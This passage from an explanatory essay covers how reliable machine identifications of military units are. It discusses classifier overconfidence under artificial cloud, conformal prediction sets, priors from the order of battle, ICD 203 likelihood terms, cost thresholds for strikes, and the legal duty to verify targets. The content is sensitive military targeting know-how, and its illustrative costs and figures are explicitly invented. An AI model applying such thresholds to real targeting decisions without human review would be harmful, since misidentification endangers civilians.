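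Lehmann and colleagues measured how large the problem can be in overhead images. They tested 16 image networks on four collections in which the task is to name the kind of scene or land cover. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity:

| Images | Average accuracy | ECE of the 16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | about 0.04 on average |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | above 0.2 for 15 of them |
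| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | from 0.32 to 0.82 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | above 0.6 for 7 of them |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | below 0.2 for 13 of them |

Nearly all the networks became overconfident. A network with an accuracy of 15% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5, all from overconfidence, has an average confidence of 65%.

The standard remedies did not solve the problem. The researchers chose each temperature on 400 clean images, as an army would have to if it had no labelled pictures of the new conditions, and temperatures chosen this way could not correct for the cloud. Averaging five versions of the classifier didn't help enough either. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Calibration on clean images was also almost no help in predicting which network would be best calibrated under cloud.

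Networks first trained on satellite or aerial images did worse than those first trained on ordinary photographs. In the two collections where all the networks received the same colour images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) under level 3 cloud was 0.44 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.25 for the photograph group, although both were equally well calibrated on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite-trained networks learned to ignore disturbances in the image, so their confidence hardly changes when the image gets worse.

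The test images showed scenes rather than vehicles, and the cloud was artificial. At level 5 the cloud covered the whole image, so low accuracy was to be expected, but a human analyst would have reported that nothing was visible. The results also undermine the common safeguard of sending only low-confidence identifications to a person. Under heavy cloud, confidence stayed so high that a person would have reviewed very few of the errors.

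*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which combines optical and radar images to map land cover, finds that several recent methods, including its own, stay close to calibrated in cloudy areas. The radar images still gave these methods good information there. The collection also routinely includes cloudy scenes, so cloud was more familiar to these methods than to the 16 networks.

For radar images of military vehicles, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists reliable uncertainty estimates among future research tasks. One possible measure is the distance from known examples, which the drone classifier used to reject unfamiliar signals. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) argues that this distance is a better warning of an unknown class than the softmax share, which tends to be overconfident. But *Adaptive Residual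 Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) notes that rejection limits tuned on a few samples become less accurate as more new types of target appear.

### Naming several units

A program can also express doubt by naming more than one unit. Conformal prediction is a way to build such a list, called a prediction set, so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes the general procedure. For units and a rate of 90%, it could go like this:

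1. Collect 99 groups of vehicles whose true units somebody has established, and which played no part in training.
2. Run the program on each group and note the probability it gives to the true type.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. (The new group will be the hundredth case, and 90 is 90% of 100.) Suppose this value is 12%.
4. For a new group, list every type with a probability of at least 12%.

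If the program gives 91% to an armoured battalion, 7% to a mechanised one and 2% to neither, the set contains only the armoured battalion. If it gives 57%, 38% and 5%, the set contains both battalions. The set grows when the program is less certain, so an operator can see at once that more than one identification is still possible.

The method works even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the limit comes from the program's actual record. Its one assumption is exchangeability, meaning the new group could just as well have been one of the 99. That assumption fails if the 99 come from exercises and the new group is at the front. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations "all too common" and says the sets can then miss their stated rate.

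A change in the mix of units is enough to break the guarantee, even if every image looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this with medical images. The 90% is an average over all types. If nine battalions in ten are mechanised, a program could reach it with sets that contain the correct type for 95% of mechanised battalions but only 45% of armoured ones. Where half the battalions are armoured, the same program's rate drops to 70%. The medical study's remedy is to use a new calibration set for each new setting, so an army would have to confirm the identity of many units in each theatre.

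A prediction set also can't contain a unit that isn't on the program's list. Even with those limits, a prediction set seems better than a single name. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that such sets improve people's decisions, though nobody seems to have tested this with analysts who identify units.

### Adding the prior

The earlier example of ten vehicles, seven labelled as tanks and three as fighting vehicles, ended with likelihood ratios and assumed that armoured units (A) and mechanised units (B) were equally common. Suppose that B is four times as common in the area, so the prior odds on A are 1 to 4:

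| Quality of the labels | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability of A if both are equally common | Probability of A if B is four times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 81 | 99% | 95% |
| 80% correct, separate errors | 12 | 92% | 75% |
| 80% correct, shared errors | 2.7 | 73% | 40% |

In the last row, the vehicles look more like an armoured unit, but a mechanised unit is still the better guess.

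The obvious source of a prior is the order of battle. If it lists 5 armoured and 20 mechanised battalions in the area, the prior odds that a unit is armoured are 1 to 4. But the analyst has to choose the area, and there is often no single right choice. The army as a whole may have four mechanised battalions for every armoured one, while the sector opposite a good tank route has equal numbers. A likelihood ratio of 12 gives a 75% probability that the unit is armoured with the first prior and 92% with the second. The software can run the calculation with two or three defensible priors, and if all the results lead to the same decision, the staff don't need to agree on which prior to use.

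Using the order of battle makes it easy to count the same intelligence twice. Suppose an analyst uses one image with a ratio of 2.7, gets 40%, and enters the result in the order of battle. The next day the program takes 40% as its prior and processes the same image again:

1/4 × 2.7 × 2.7 = 1.8, or a probability of 65%

A third round gives 83%.

An operator can make the same mistake without any software. If a display shows 85% and the calculation assumed equal priors, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. If the prior odds of an armoured unit are actually 1 to 4, the probability should be 59%, so the operator is right to lower the figure. But if the 85% already includes those odds, lowering it because armoured units are rare in the area counts the prior twice. The display therefore has to show the prior next to the result.

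### How likely, and how well founded

American intelligence agencies separate the probability of a judgement from the quality of its basis. The rule is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts know as ICD 203. For probability, it gives fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
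| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

By this scale, "likely an armoured battalion" allows up to a 45% chance that it is something else. Voss (2025) warns that this may surprise some decision-makers in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on intelligence and the law of war. She also cites a Pentagon finding that its operations and intelligence staffs use different standards for such words. A language model may use "likely" in yet another sense, so it is safer for the software to use the calculated number to pick the word from the table.

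Agencies have also tried stating confidence in numbers. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA article.

The rule also covers analytic confidence, which describes how good the sources and reasoning are. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. But the directive does not define "high" or "low" confidence, and according to researchers at the US National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have used the levels inconsistently.

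ODNI wrote the directive for analysts and it does not mention software, but the distinction also fits a machine's suggestions well. For example, a system might give two identifications a probability of 75% each. The first is based on ten vehicles in a single radar image, and would fall to 40% if the labelling errors had a common cause. The second is based on three weeks of images and radio signals, and would stay at or above 70% under any reasonable change to the assumptions. Both are equally likely to be right on present information, but the first could change with the next image. A display could present the first identification like this: "This is likely an armoured battalion (75%). Confidence in the judgement is low, because it rests on one image and an untested assumption about the errors."

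Voss writes that people tend to accept or reject evidence of uncertain accuracy completely because they find it hard to work with, a habit that such wording might counter. An operator who completely accepts the 75% identification passes on "armoured battalion" as a fact.

### How sure is sure enough

The probability an operator needs depends on what the operator is about to do. Let p be the probability that the identification is right, C_fp the cost of acting when it is wrong (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of holding back when it is right (a false negative). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_fp, and the expected cost of holding back is p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when:

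p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

Here are three actions with invented costs. Only the ratio within each row matters:

| Action | What has to be true | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly holding back | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look | It is an armoured battalion | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Move the anti-tank reserve | It is an armoured battalion | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Strike the vehicles | They are enemy military vehicles | 99 | 1 | 99% |

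The ten vehicle identifications gave a 75% probability of an armoured unit if their errors were independent, which was enough to send the drone and move the reserve, but only 40% if the errors were shared, which was enough only to send the drone. A wasted drone flight does little harm, so even weak evidence can justify sending the drone.

Neither figure can justify a strike. Both are below 99%, and the calculation compared two kinds of military unit without considering that the vehicles might be civilian. Armoured and mechanised battalions are both military targets, so confusing them may not make a strike unlawful, but mistaking a convoy of farm machinery or buses for either one would. The three-way result was 57% armoured, 38% mechanised and 5% neither, which gives a 95% chance that the unit is one of the two military types. An analyst would have to find out how much of the remaining 5%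 is civilian before comparing the result with the threshold for a strike.

The formula also depends on good calibration, most of all at high thresholds. If a system's "99%" is really 90%, a strike is ten times as likely to be a mistake as the staff believe. A claim of 99% is hard to check, because even 300 correct identifications in a row would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence.

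### The legal duty to verify

The law of war requires any remaining feasible check, even when an identification is above the threshold. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty but generally accepts this provision as customary law, according to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019). The Red Cross's 1987 commentary, which Voss quotes, says that commanders with even slight doubt must ask for more information and, if need be, order more reconnaissance.

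Algeria stated in a declaration reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time. On that reading, software may make the duty more demanding, because a staff that can compare a target with a current public map in seconds will find it hard to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

The treaty sets no percentage. It says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, counts as civilian too. Schmitt and Schauss argue that some doubt is nevertheless lawful and that the acceptable amount depends on the target. They compare two products:

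value of the intended effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The left side includes the probability of a correct identification, and the right side the probability of a mistaken one. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy the target whether the identification is correct or mistaken, and destroying the target is certain to have the intended effect, this reduces to the earlier threshold formula.

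Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically. If the benefit of destroying an enemy headquarters were nine times the harm of hitting the wrong building, the formula alone would allow a strike at just over 10% confidence, even though the building would probably be the wrong one. They accept that evidence can be too speculative to support any attack. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose rival view they discuss, sets a higher minimum for attacks on people. He argues that the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and that the attacker needs still more certainty as the target's military value falls.

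Another scholar, Geoffrey Corn, would require less information for military equipment than for objects that are normally civilian. By that standard, a compact car of the kind some Russian regiments use in assaults would need more evidence than a tank, even if a program gave both identifications 85% confidence.

### What the operator should ask

Voss lists questions that decision-makers should put to intelligence staff, including how accurate a piece of intelligence is, what else could explain it, and what could disprove it. For a machine's suggestion, six questions cover most of the ground. The answers here are for the ten vehicles and are invented:

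| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the sensors detect? | Ten vehicles, seven labelled tank and three labelled fighting vehicle |
| When? | Once, five hours ago |
| Which sensors? | One radar satellite, with no photographs or radio signals |
| What else fits? | A mechanised battalion with a tank company attached, or decoys |
| What would look different if this were wrong? | A mechanised battalion would have many more fighting vehicles nearby |
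| How has the system done in these conditions? | 80% of vehicle labels correct on open ground, no test in snow, no test on whole units |

The fifth question is easy to skip, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Voss notes that the US military cited this tendency as one reason for its drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, when it mistook an aid worker for a member of the Islamic State. ODNI likewise asks analysts to name the signs that would change their judgement.

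The answer to the fifth question also shows where to send the drone. Another picture of a tank would add little. Suppose the drone searches the next two fields for fighting vehicles. It would find a large group there 70% of the time if the battalion is mechanised and 10% of the time if it is armoured. The probability of an armoured battalion then falls from 75% to 30% if the drone finds such a group, and rises to 90% if it doesn't.

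### Is there time to ask?

A fair objection to such a checklist is that an officer with 45 seconds per target will not work through six questions, and neither will a Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming. Voss accepts that urgency sometimes leaves no choice, but she writes that in other cases commanders choose a quick answer over a more complete one, and should do so knowingly.

But the system can give the operator most of the answers. It already records the detections, their times and which sensors made them, and its matching program has to calculate the alternatives anyway. Engineers can list the differences that best distinguish two types of unit when they write the templates. They can also store the system's test results in a table by terrain, weather and viewing angle, so that the software can look up the right row. All of this fits on a small panel beside the suggestion. In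 the combat-identification experiment with 24 participants, people who knew how reliable an aid was used it better.

The software can also flag in advance which suggestions need a closer look. Because the 16 networks still reported high confidence under cloud, it should consider the conditions as well as the stated confidence. It would send a suggestion to an analyst, even at 99% confidence, if there was snow and no test results for it, a large gap in viewing angle, or an old record. This would slow the work most in unfamiliar conditions, where errors are most likely.

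The operator still has to judge some things, such as whether the enemy wanted the vehicles to be seen. Someone also has to run the tests that fill the table. If the relevant test hasn't been run, the panel should show "not tested" next to the 85% confidence.
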